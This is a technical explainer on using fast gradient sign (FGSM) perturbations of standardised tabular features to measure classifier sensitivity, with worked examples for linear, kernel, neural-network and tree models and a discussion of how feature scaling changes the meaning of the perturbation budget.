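# Fast gradient sign perturbations of standardised features as a measure of classifier sensitivity

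## How the test works

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) slightly changes a trained classifier's input to make the classifier fail. It moves every number in the input up or down by the same small amount, choosing for each the direction that increases the classifier's error. In images, the numbers are pixel brightnesses. In standardised features, they are measurements rescaled to a common unit. To measure sensitivity on these features, evaluators apply changes of the same size to the inputs of several kinds of classifier and count how many answers change.

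Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (December 2014). Two groups had already used gradients in 2013 to find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Those groups solved an optimisation problem for each input, which FGSM replaced with a single step.

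### The loss and its gradient

A classifier maps a list of numbers to a label, usually by first computing a score or a probability. Suppose a fraud model reads the transaction amount and account age from a bank's table and returns a probability of fraud. The loss measures how bad that answer is, given the true label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. If a transaction is fraudulent, a probability of 0.70 gives a loss of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.42 gives a loss of about 0.87.

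The loss depends on both the model's weights and its input. FGSM holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each input feature, and moves the input to raise the loss. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, explains the attack by contrasting it with training, which holds the data fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per feature, and a positive entry means that raising the feature raises the loss.

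Neural networks compute this gradient by backpropagation, which is also used to train them. For logistic regression, it can be derived in one line of algebra. A decision tree's output jumps at thresholds and is flat in between, so evaluators usually have to use a gradient from another model.

### Standardised features

Amounts come in euros and account ages in months, so "move every feature by 0.5" would mean half a euro and half a month, two changes that have nothing in common. Standardisation puts each column in units of its own spread:

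z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The usual Python tool, scikit-learn's *StandardScaler*, computes each feature's mean and standard deviation from the training rows, stores them, and uses them to standardise later data. Suppose the training amounts have mean 80 euros and standard deviation 50, and the account ages have mean 60 months and standard deviation 40. A payment of 100 euros from a 48-month-old account then becomes the vector (0.4, −0.3).

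The scaler's means and standard deviations must be calculated from the training data alone. If test rows are included, information about them leaks into the model and the performance estimate comes out too favourable. The test rows must still pass through the same fitted scaler. In a scikit-learn demonstration, leaving them unscaled raised a linear regression's mean squared error from 0.90 to 62.80. The scaler also defines the unit for the size of the FGSM attack, so refitting it on different rows changes the attack.

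### The step and its budget

Call the change to the input δ, with one entry δᵢ per feature. The maximum norm of δ is its largest entry, ignoring signs:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

Under the constraint ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, every feature may change at once, but none by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The allowed inputs form a box around the original, 2ε wide along each feature. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this norm by the limits of measurement precision. An 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that, however many pixels change.

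The attack itself is one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its true label, θ the model's weights, J the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to x. The sign function turns each positive entry into +1 and each negative entry into −1.

Suppose the fraud model is a logistic regression with weight 1.5 on the standardised amount, weight −0.8 on the standardised age, and no constant term. A payment at (0.4, −0.3) gets a score of 0.84, which is a fraud probability of 0.70. If the payment is fraud, the gradient of the loss is about (−0.45, 0.24) and its sign is (−1, +1). With ε = 0.25, the altered input is (0.15, −0.05) and the probability falls to 0.57, so the payment is still classified as fraud. With ε = 0.5, the input becomes (−0.1, 0.2) and the probability falls to 0.42, so the classification changes to "legitimate". In raw units, the change at ε = 0.5 lowers the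 amount from 100 to 75 euros and raises the account age from 48 to 68 months.

Only the signs of −0.45 and 0.24 affected the step, so both features moved the full distance and the altered input landed on a corner of the box. That corner is the worst point in the box for a linear model, but only a guess at the worst point for a curved model, because it is based on the slope at a single point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is designed to improve on this guess by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one.

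### The procedure over a whole test set

1. Split the data into training and test rows, fit the scaler on the training rows, and transform both parts with it.
2. Train every model on the same standardised training features.
3. At each test example, compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the features, using the true label.
4. Add ε times the sign of that gradient.
5. Classify the altered vector with the unchanged model and record whether the answer is right.
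6. Repeat for a list of budgets, with ε = 0 among them as the baseline.

In *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, Scholten (2026) followed this pattern on synthetic tables, with a 75/25 split and perturbation budgets up to 1.0. The thesis compares logistic regression and a linear support vector machine with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. For the support vector machine, Scholten took the attack direction from the weight vector.

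The range of perturbation budgets varies between studies. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, used ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.3. The accuracy of their small neural network on a table of phishing websites fell from about 91% to 30% at the largest budget. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, ran a multi-step attack related to FGSM on network-traffic data at five budgets from 0.05 to 0.5. At every budget they also perturbed the features with random noise of the same maximum size, a control that takes little compute and is worth copying. The gap between the attack and noise results shows how much of the effect comes from the choice of direction rather than from perturbation alone.

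A single budget gives one point on what may be a strongly bent curve. In Inkawhich's demonstration on handwritten digits, a network's accuracy goes from 99.12% with no attack to 96.05% at ε = 0.05, 48.59% at 0.2 and 14.11% at 0.3. An evaluator who tried only 0.05 would have called the network sturdy. Two models' curves can also cross, and then the choice of budget decides which of them looks better. (The digit budgets are in pixel units, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even though the network reads standardised pixels. Inkawhich's code undoes the scaling, takes the step, clips the result to the legal range and scales it again. So a reported epsilon needs its input space stated next to it.)

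The test can also estimate the smallest budget that changes each example's label. Scholten did this by binary search between 0 and 4, running an attack at each trial budget until the interval was narrower than 0.001. The estimate is an upper bound on the true minimum adversarial budget, because a successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation of that size exists, but a better attack might have succeeded at a smaller budget where this one failed.

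### Two ways of counting

Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly after the perturbation. Attack success rate is the share of the model's initially correct classifications that the perturbation makes incorrect.

Suppose model A classifies 90 of 100 test examples correctly before the attack and 63 after it, and no wrong answer becomes right. Its adversarial accuracy is 63%, and the attack's success rate is 30% because it broke 27 of the 90 correct answers. Under the same conditions, model B classifies 80 correctly before the attack and 60 after it. Its adversarial accuracy is lower, at 60%, but the attack's success rate is also lower, at 25%.

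| | Correct before | Correct after | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 63 | 63% | 30% |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 60% | 25% |

Model A is more robust by adversarial accuracy, and model B is more robust by attack success rate. These rankings are consistent because, if the attack corrects no errors, adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy times (1 − attack success rate), and A's higher clean accuracy outweighs its larger proportional loss. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) note in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, that the two measures add up to 100% only when the evaluator attacks just the examples the model originally classified correctly and uses those as the denominator for both.

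The distinction between adversarial accuracy and success rate hardly matters on an easy task. Inkawhich's code skips the 88 digits that the network misclassified before the attack but keeps them in the denominator of 10,000. At ε = 0.3 that gives an adversarial accuracy of 14.1%, and the same counts give a success rate of 85.8%, so the two add up to almost 100%. Tabular data are often harder to classify than digits. Rajhans and Khawarey's network for intrusion detection had a clean accuracy of 74%, so about a quarter of the test set already counted as errors before any attack.

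Attack success rate is the more direct measure for comparing local sensitivity because it excludes examples the model misclassified before the perturbation. However, each model is tested on a different set of examples, those it classified correctly, and a poor model may have classified correctly only the easy ones far from its decision boundary. Counting only the examples that every model classified correctly removes this difference but reduces the sample size.

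It is usually safe to assume that the perturbation corrects no errors, because the step is meant to raise the loss, which makes wrong predictions worse. But on a nonlinear model, a large step can overshoot into a region where the prediction is correct. Skipping the examples that the model misclassifies before the perturbation, as Inkawhich does, avoids this problem.

### Three things called "feature space"

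The term "features" has several uses, and a perturbation budget means something different in each. In work on tabular data, features are the columns themselves, such as transaction amounts or laboratory values, which may be standardised.

In other cases, the features are quantities computed from a raw object, such as edge statistics from an image, frequency bands from a sound recording, or average spending from a transaction history. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature map as a function φ that takes an object z, such as an image or a program, and returns a vector x = φ(z) of n numbers. The fast gradient sign attack then perturbs x but not z.

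Their definition also covers a neural network's hidden activations, the vectors it computes internally, which is what many deep learning papers mean by "feature space". Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbing hidden layers during training and found that unbounded activations grew very large, which made a perturbation of fixed size negligible. A network's activations therefore have no fixed scale during training. They are also specific to one network, and a logistic regression on the original table has no counterpart to them.

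Tests on standardised features use table columns and computed features, because classical classifiers and neural networks can all take the same vector of these features as input. If someone extracts activations from a frozen network and trains a support vector machine on them, those activations also count as computed features.

### Sensitivity is not yet security

The fraud example succeeded by making an account 20 months older, which no fraudster can do. FGSM treats every feature as freely and independently adjustable, which is false for most tables. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort restricted features into those that cannot change (a date of birth), those with a fixed type or range (a yes/no flag cannot be 0.3), and those tied to one another, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. A small numerical change can also change the correct answer. For example, a lender's model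 makes no mistake if it refuses a loan after one column changes from "employed" to "unemployed".

A perturbed vector x + δ of computed features is also hard to turn back into a real object. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a feature map usually cannot be inverted, so the vector may not correspond to any image, program or payment history, and that an attacker who modifies a real object will usually change other features as well. For this reason, Nassiri and colleagues describe their results as vulnerability in "model space" and do not claim that anyone could send network traffic matching the perturbed rows.

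Rajhans and Khawarey concede that attackers cannot adjust all features independently, but defend the test as a realistic upper bound on what an attacker could do. That seems too generous because, although the box overstates an attacker's freedom to change features independently, it understates how far an attacker can change any one feature. For example, a fraudster who can choose the amount can lower it by three standard deviations as easily as by 0.3.

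A low success rate is also weak evidence of security because FGSM is a weak attack on classifiers with curved decision boundaries. It has full knowledge of the model, an advantage NIST says attackers are given mainly to test the worst case. But its single step can miss perturbations that a longer search would find, and NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

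## What one gradient-sign step measures in each model family

For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst point in the box. The proof takes a few lines and also gives a formula for the smallest budget that changes the label. For other model families, the same step gives an approximation or nothing.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both have this form, and differ in how training chooses w and b. If the input changes by δ, the score changes by

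w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose the true class is positive, so the attack has to lower the score. Each δᵢ can independently take any value from −ε to ε, so the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ is lowest when each term is lowest. The minimum of each term is −ε|wᵢ|, reached when the feature moves by ε against the sign of its weight. The score can therefore fall by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. If the true class is negative, the signs reverse and the score can rise by the same amount.

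FGSM makes exactly this move. Write y = +1 or −1 for the true class and p for the probability that logistic regression gives it. The gradient of the loss is −y(1 − p)w, and since 1 − p is positive, its signs are those of −yw. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument. (The worst-case training loss they print is right only for positive examples. For negative ones it lowers the loss where it should raise it.)

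The label changes once ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the size of the score, so for a correctly classified example

minimum adversarial budget = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

An evaluator can compute a linear model's whole robustness curve from this formula without running an attack. The adversarial accuracy at ε is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and whose minimum budget exceeds ε. Running FGSM as well mostly serves to check the attack code.

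For example, a linear classifier on three standardised features has weights w = (1.2, −0.8, 0.5) and constant b = 0.1. A positive example at x = (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) has a score of 0.72 + 0.32 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.24. The L1 norm of the weights is 2.5, so the minimum budget is 1.24 / 2.5 = 0.496.

| ε | Perturbed input | Score | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) | 1.24 | 0.776 |
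| 0.3 | (0.3, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.49 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | (0.1, 0.1, −0.3) | −0.01 | 0.498 |

If the same three weights belong to a support vector machine, the training loss doesn't always give FGSM a usable gradient. That loss, the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − y·s), which is flat wherever the example is correctly classified with a score beyond 1. At 1.24 the gradient is exactly zero, so FGSM would leave the input unchanged. The evaluator has to differentiate the score instead, which gives the weight vector, the direction Scholten used. The step is then exact for the support vector machine too.

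The L1 norm appears in the formula because the budget limits the largest change to any single feature. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the divisor would be the Euclidean norm of w, as in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). The example's Euclidean distance to the boundary is 1.24 / 1.53 = 0.81, and the shortest path runs along w, changing the heavily weighted features most. The max-norm attack changes all three features equally, so its perturbation has a slightly greater Euclidean length (0.86), but no feature changes by more than 0.496.

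The effect of the sign step also depends on the number of features. With n features of average absolute weight m, the step moves the score by εmn, so for a fixed ε the effect grows with n, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. If each feature instead moves up or down by ε at random, the average change in the score is zero and its typical size is ε times the Euclidean norm of w, or εm√n if the weights are equally large. In that case, FGSM is ten times as strong as noise of the same maximum size on a table with 100 columns, but only twice as strong on a table with four. A small gap between attack and noise may therefore just reflect a small number of columns.

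Exactness also requires that there be only two classes. With more, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of the directions towards each rival class, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. Suppose two rivals are equally likely, with directions (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1). The weighted sum points along (0.1, 0.1), so FGSM raises both features by ε and closes each score gap by only 0.1ε. Raising the first feature and lowering the second would close the first gap by 1.9ε. The exact calculation for several classes is to divide the score gap for each rival by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, then take the smallest result. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, prove the Euclidean version of this rule.

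### Label changes can be compared, loss increases cannot

Multiply w and b by the same positive constant c. Every score grows by that factor, but no score changes sign, so the new model gives every input the same label as the old one. The minimum budget stays the same as well, since c appears in both |w·x + b| and ‖w‖₁ and cancels. The probabilities do change, and the loss and its gradient change with them. For the example above:

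| c | Probability of the true class | L1 norm of the loss gradient | Loss increase at ε = 0.5 | Minimum budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.562 | 0.219 | 0.117 | 0.496 |
| 1 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.444 | 0.496 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.025 | 0.716 | 0.496 |

By gradient norm, the model with c = 5 looks the least sensitive. By loss increase it looks the most sensitive. All three draw the same boundary, and FGSM fools each of them at the same ε. The gradient is small at c = 5 because the model is already almost certain, which flattens the loss near the example and steepens it close to the boundary. (At a large enough c the computed gradient rounds to zero and FGSM stops moving, a simple case of gradient masking.)

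Scores from different model families differ by more than a constant. A support vector machine's score is not a log-odds, and a network trained for longer often becomes more confident without moving its boundary much. So a gradient norm of 0.5 in one model and 0.05 in another is not evidence that the first is easier to fool. A label change at a stated perturbation budget, on the same standardised features, means the same thing for any classifier.

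Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), using 388 clothing images that all their models classified correctly. For each image and model, they used binary search with a strong attack to estimate the smallest perturbation that changed the classification, then took the ratios between models. For the median image, kernel logistic regression required a larger perturbation than networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed examples. Rescaling a model's scores would not change these ratios, but they could mislead if the attack worked better on one model family than on another, because the estimates are upper bounds.

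An RBF network's output peaks around a stored centre and fades with distance. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM made one misclassify more than half of the digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. They called RBF networks naturally immune to adversarial examples because of this low confidence, but the network is not immune in a test that counts labels.

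### Gaussian-kernel machines

A kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to the training examples:

s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Training sets the coefficients αᵢ, and a support vector machine includes the constant b. The Gaussian kernel is K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with Euclidean distance. Differentiating gives

∇s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (xᵢ − x) / ℓ²

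Each training point with a positive coefficient contributes a vector pointing from x towards that point, and each one with a negative coefficient contributes a vector pointing away from it. For a coefficient of 1, the vector's length peaks at 0.61/ℓ when the training point is a distance ℓ from x, then falls to 0.033/ℓ at 3ℓ and about 0.00002/ℓ at 5ℓ.

FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the step does not shrink as the gradient fades. A gradient of 0.00002 moves every feature by the full ε, just as a gradient of 2 would. Far from the data, however, the signs depend on only the few nearest training points. The score there is also close to b, so the model gives almost every input the same label and there may be no boundary nearby for the step to cross.

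A large step can also move an input past the region where the model misclassifies it. For example, a model with one feature and a length scale of 0.5 might have a positive training point at 0 with coefficient +1, a negative one at 1 with coefficient −1, and b = 0.1. A positive example at 0.4 has a score of 0.34. The attack moves it to the right, and at ε = 0.5 it reaches 0.9, next to the negative training point, where the score is −0.68. At ε = 2 it reaches 2.4, far beyond both training points, where the score is +0.08 and the classification is correct again.

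The Gaussian kernel depends on Euclidean distance, and a step of ε in each of n features moves the input a distance of ε√n, so even budgets well below 2 can move it far. With 30 features, a budget of 0.4 moves it 2.2 units. If a Gaussian support vector machine recovers at large budgets, overshoot is a more likely explanation than robustness.

Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines were more robust with shorter length scales and less robust with smoother kernels. The length-scale result is not obvious from the gradient formula, because a shorter length scale also makes the peak slope steeper. Vanishing gradients could produce the same pattern by making the attack fail, but when they checked with a gradient-free attack, they found no general sign of this in the kernel machines themselves.

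### Neural networks

For a network, the step rests on replacing the loss J near x with its tangent plane:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ∇J·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. FGSM maximises the middle term, by the same argument as for linear classifiers with ∇J in place of the weights, which gives a first-order estimate of ε‖∇J‖₁ for the loss increase. Yadav and colleagues use the same expansion for adversarial training of kernel machines, adding ε times this norm to the ordinary loss. The estimate omits the curvature term, which grows with ε², so doubling ε doubles the estimated increase and quadruples the leading error.

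Curvature can help or hinder the attack. Suppose the true class's score minus its rival's is 0.4 − 2ε + 2ε² along the FGSM direction. The tangent plane at ε = 0 gives a boundary at ε = 0.2. The actual margin reaches zero at about 0.28, stays negative until about 0.72, then turns positive again, so FGSM fails at ε = 0.25, succeeds at 0.5 and fails at 0.8.

The true worst-case accuracy cannot rise in this way. Every perturbation allowed at 0.5 is also allowed at 0.8, so a better attack with the larger budget could take the shorter step. If a robustness curve turns upwards, the attack has therefore failed to find the worst case. This also affects binary search for the minimum budget using FGSM, which works reliably only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one.

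In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) bound the forecast's error for a plain gradient step, which keeps the gradient's proportions as well as its signs. The error, as a fraction of the forecast change, is at most the largest relative change in the gradient within the distance the step covers. If the gradient changes by no more than 10% within that distance, the forecast is right to within 10%. For the sign step, the same reasoning with the L1 norm gives an absolute error of at most ε times the largest L1 change in the gradient along the step.

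Dividing a network's score by the L1 norm of its gradient estimates the smallest perturbation budget that changes the prediction, but the estimate may be too high or too low. If an FGSM step changes the prediction, the budget it used is an upper bound on that minimum.

### Trees and nearest neighbours

A decision tree's output is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero at almost every input and undefined at the thresholds. The sign of zero is zero, so code that runs FGSM on a tree returns the original input and reports a success rate of 0%. The same is true of random forests and boosted ensembles, because a sum of trees is also flat between thresholds.

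A tree's minimum budget can still be tiny. If a tree flags every payment whose standardised amount exceeds 0.55, a fraudulent payment at 0.60 is no longer flagged once the amount falls by 0.05. The same is true of a nearest-neighbour classifier that takes an unweighted vote. The vote stays constant while the set of nearest neighbours stays the same, then jumps when one training point replaces another in that set. If a paper reports a zero success rate for FGSM on a tree ensemble without explaining where the gradient came from, the result is uninformative.

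### Are networks vulnerable because they are linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models, whereas some earlier researchers had blamed extreme non-linearity. Common building blocks such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, are close to linear by design because linear parts are easier to train. Many tiny changes can then add up across the thousands of inputs to a near-linear function, which is the εmn effect.

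Goodfellow and colleagues' evidence for linearity was that a linear attack requiring so little computation works at all, and that it works over a wide range of perturbation sizes. When they moved one handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the predictions stayed wrong over a long stretch. Where a deep network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an example made for the network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the network and an RBF model. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

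According to the theory, a linear classifier cannot be constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs. A network with a hidden layer can represent such a function, but ordinary training does not favour one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so its input space divides into many linear pieces. Their algorithm follows a straight line through the input space and records every point where a unit switches. They used it to count the linear pieces per unit of distance along lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and did the same for random perturbations of equal size.

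The lines crossed many pieces, and more in the FGSM direction than in the random one. For normally trained networks on one of the two image collections, the median ratio of piece density along the FGSM line to that along the random line was 1.36, with quartiles of 0.99 and 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, and found an average error above 250%. They concluded that they had falsified the theory's basic assumption.

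They refuted the strict form of the theory, that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. But they acknowledge that the theory needs only a reasonably constant gradient. A count of pieces is weak evidence about that, because a line can cross a thousand pieces with only a slight change in gradient from each to the next. The ratio of 1.36 is also modest, and about a quarter of the lines showed no excess.

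The 250% figure is more damaging because it shows that the tangent plane predicted the function's values poorly, but the signs of the gradient could still have been right. If the gradient goes from (1, 1) to (3.5, 3.5), it has changed by 250%, yet the FGSM direction is still the best one, and the function changes faster along it than predicted. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose lines that ended in a misclassification, so the step had succeeded in every case they measured.

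Adversarial training raises a different problem for the phrase "too linear". It makes networks more robust but also appears to make them more linear, which is the opposite of what we would expect if linearity caused the weakness. In the same study, adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, robustly trained models had a local linearity error about two orders of magnitude lower than that of a normally trained model. This error is a squared difference between losses, so part of the drop may come from a shallower loss rather than a straighter one, as in the table of rescaled models above.

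By the minimum-budget formula, a linear function is hard to fool if its slope is small relative to its score. How close a function is to linear determines how well one FGSM step approximates the worst case, while the ratio of score to slope determines how bad that worst case is. Adversarial training can plausibly increase both linearity and this ratio.

### Later theory

Bubeck and colleagues have since proved a version of the linear explanation for two-layer networks with random weights. Their input vector has d entries and Euclidean length √d, about the length of a row of d standardised features. With high probability, the score and the length of its gradient are of order 1, and the curvature is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. A step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of the score, and the gradient barely changes over such a short distance.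 They present this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the result to other kinds of hidden unit, showing that the perturbation needed shrinks towards zero relative to the input as the dimensions grow.

The dependence on d matters for tabular data. If the score is 1 and the gradient has length 1 with roughly Gaussian entries, a sign step needs a budget of about 1.25/√d. That is 0.023 standard deviations for 3,000 inputs and 0.23 for 30 columns. The approximations behind the theorems are also weakest when d is that small.

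These networks are also untrained, which *Feature Averaging* (2024) notes is true of this whole line of work. That paper proves that adversarial examples exist for certain trained networks, on a different data distribution, because of the solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

Melamed and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the theorems with the count of linear pieces. Following Bubeck and colleagues, they distinguish three distances from an input. A ReLU network is exactly linear very close to the input and highly irregular far from it. At the intermediate distance, where the nearest adversarial examples lie, the network has many linear pieces but is almost linear overall. They measured how much the gradient changed within the usual attack budget for two robustly trained image networks. It hardly changed along random directions, but it changed more along the gradient direction because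 small deviations accumulated. As Sotoudeh and Thakur had also found, the networks were less linear along the direction an attacker uses than along a random one, even though robustly trained networks tend to be more linear than others.

The linear formula still had some predictive value. Melamed and colleagues ranked the possible wrong classes by score gap divided by gradient difference and targeted the top nine. This attack made every network they tried misclassify all the images that a standard suite of strong attacks had, and on most networks a few more. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points more than the suite did, but took a fraction of the computing time.

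More recent measurements of the boundary are also mixed. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 small photographs for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, which supports Goodfellow's claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. But the boundary curved more within these adversarial directions than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened it, but in normally trained networks it tended to curve away from the image, so a step slightly off the best direction has to go further to reach the boundary than it would if the boundary were flat.

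Other researchers argue that linearity is not enough to cause adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes them to the excessive dimension of the set of inputs a network assigns to a class. It also describes an objection by Tanay and Griffin (2016), who argued that a decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

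Tilting is easy to reproduce in tabular data. Suppose the first feature of the worked example appears twice, as happens when a table holds the same amount before and after a trivial fee. A fitted model might give the two copies weights of 3.2 and −2.0 instead of a single weight of 1.2. The copies agree on every real row, so the score is still 1.24 and no prediction changes. However, the L1 norm rises from 2.5 to 6.5, and the minimum budget falls from 0.496 to 0.191, because FGSM lowers one copy and raises the other. A penalty on squared weights would push the two weights towards 0.6 each, which brings the budget back to 0.496. Two logistic regressions with identical test accuracy can therefore differ by a factor of 2.6 in measured sensitivity because of one regularisation setting.

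## What the budget means, and why it does not carry over to another input space

In the duplicated-column example, one regularisation setting changed the minimum adversarial budget by a factor of 2.6. Changing the features' units can change the budget far more, even though the model, the record and every prediction stay the same.

### A tenth of a standard deviation

On standardised features, ε = 0.1 lets the attack move every column at once by a tenth of its standard deviation in the training data. In the fraud model, where two columns have standard deviations of 50 euros and 40 months, the attack can change them by 5 euros and 4 months. These changes are comparable only if the standard deviation describes the spread of both columns well, and for many columns it doesn't.

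Payment amounts usually have a long right tail. Suppose their logarithms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the median payment is 50 euros. The amounts then have a standard deviation of about 108 euros, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of about 11 euros. That is 22% of the median payment but only 1% of a 1,000-euro payment. If the evaluator standardises the logarithm instead, the same ε changes every payment by about 10%. Which version is better depends on whether the classifier's answer should stay the same under small changes in euros or under small percentage changes.

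Outliers distort the budget more. Suppose 1,000 payments have a standard deviation of 50 euros, and a clerk enters one payment of 100 euros as 100,000. The standard deviation rises to about 3,160 euros, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of 316 euros instead of 5. A linear model could compensate with a larger weight on the column and keep its accuracy, so the mistake might never show up in the clean results.

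A 0/1 flag that is true in a share p of the rows has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Flipping it takes 2 standard deviations if p is one half and about 10 if p is 1%, so no budget below 2 can flip any flag. A budget of ε = 0.1 moves the flag by only 0.05 or 0.01 in these two cases, to a value that no record contains. This shifts the log-odds of a logistic regression in proportion to the flag's weight, but it doesn't change the output of a tree that splits the flag at 0.5. In a table with many flags, logistic regression can therefore look more sensitive than a tree because of its response to records that could never occur.

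One-hot columns, which represent a category by a single 1 among zeros, have the same problem, and their values also depend on each other. With five equally common regions, each column has a standard deviation of 0.4, and FGSM at ε = 0.1 might turn (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (0.96, 0.04, 0.04, −0.04, 0.04). A real change of region moves two columns by 2.5 standard deviations each and does not change the other three.

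The budget also does not account for how columns vary together. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang et al., 2024) proposes several measures of how conspicuous a change to a table row is. One is the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀV⁻¹δ), where V is the covariance matrix of the data. It is large when a change goes against the usual correlations. For two standardised columns with a correlation of 0.99, raising both by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.10. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 1.41, although the largest change to any one column is the same. The signs of the gradient alone determine which of these changes FGSM makes, and in the duplicated-column example it moved the two columns in opposite directions.

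He et al. also worry about attacks that disturb narrowly distributed columns. To detect them, they divide each column's change by its standard deviation and add up the results. An FGSM step on n standardised numerical columns always scores nε on this measure, so standardisation accounts for unequal spreads, but it does not prevent their other examples, such as an age that goes from 20 to 120 or an age that no longer matches the age group in the next column.

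Clipping, which returns altered values to their legal range, fixes the impossible ages but changes the budget. If most customers have zero missed payments, the attack can only raise that feature for them. The limits also need converting to standardised units. With a mean of 80 euros and a standard deviation of 50, the legal minimum of 0 euros becomes −1.6. Code written for images usually clips to between 0 and 1, which on standardised features would change the payment at (0.4, −0.3) to (0.4, 0) even at ε = 0.

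### One classifier, three budgets

Suppose the three-feature classifier from the previous section predicts whether a customer will open a savings account. Its features are income, with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros and a range of 200,000; age, with a standard deviation of 10 years and a range of 60; and the interest rate on offer, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a range of 8. The standardised weights, in the same order, are (1.2, −0.8, 0.5), and the customer's score is 1.24.

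A standardised feature is (x − μ) / σ, so the score can also be written in raw units:

w·z + b = Σᵢ (wᵢ / σᵢ) xᵢ + constant

Each raw weight is the standardised weight wᵢ divided by the feature's standard deviation σᵢ. If the evaluator instead scales each feature to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range Rᵢ, the weight becomes wᵢRᵢ / σᵢ. The score is 1.24 in every version because the function and the customer are the same, but the L1 norm of the weights changes. The minimum budget is the score divided by that norm, so it changes too.

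| Input space | Absolute weights | L1 norm | Minimum budget | Income | Age | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.496 | −9,920 euros | +4.96 years | −0.99 points |
| Raw | 0.00006, 0.08, 0.25 | 0.33006 | 3.76 | −3.76 euros | +3.76 years | −3.76 points |
| Scaled to [0,1] | 12, 4.8, 2 | 18.8 | 0.066 | −13,191 euros | +3.96 years | −0.53 points |

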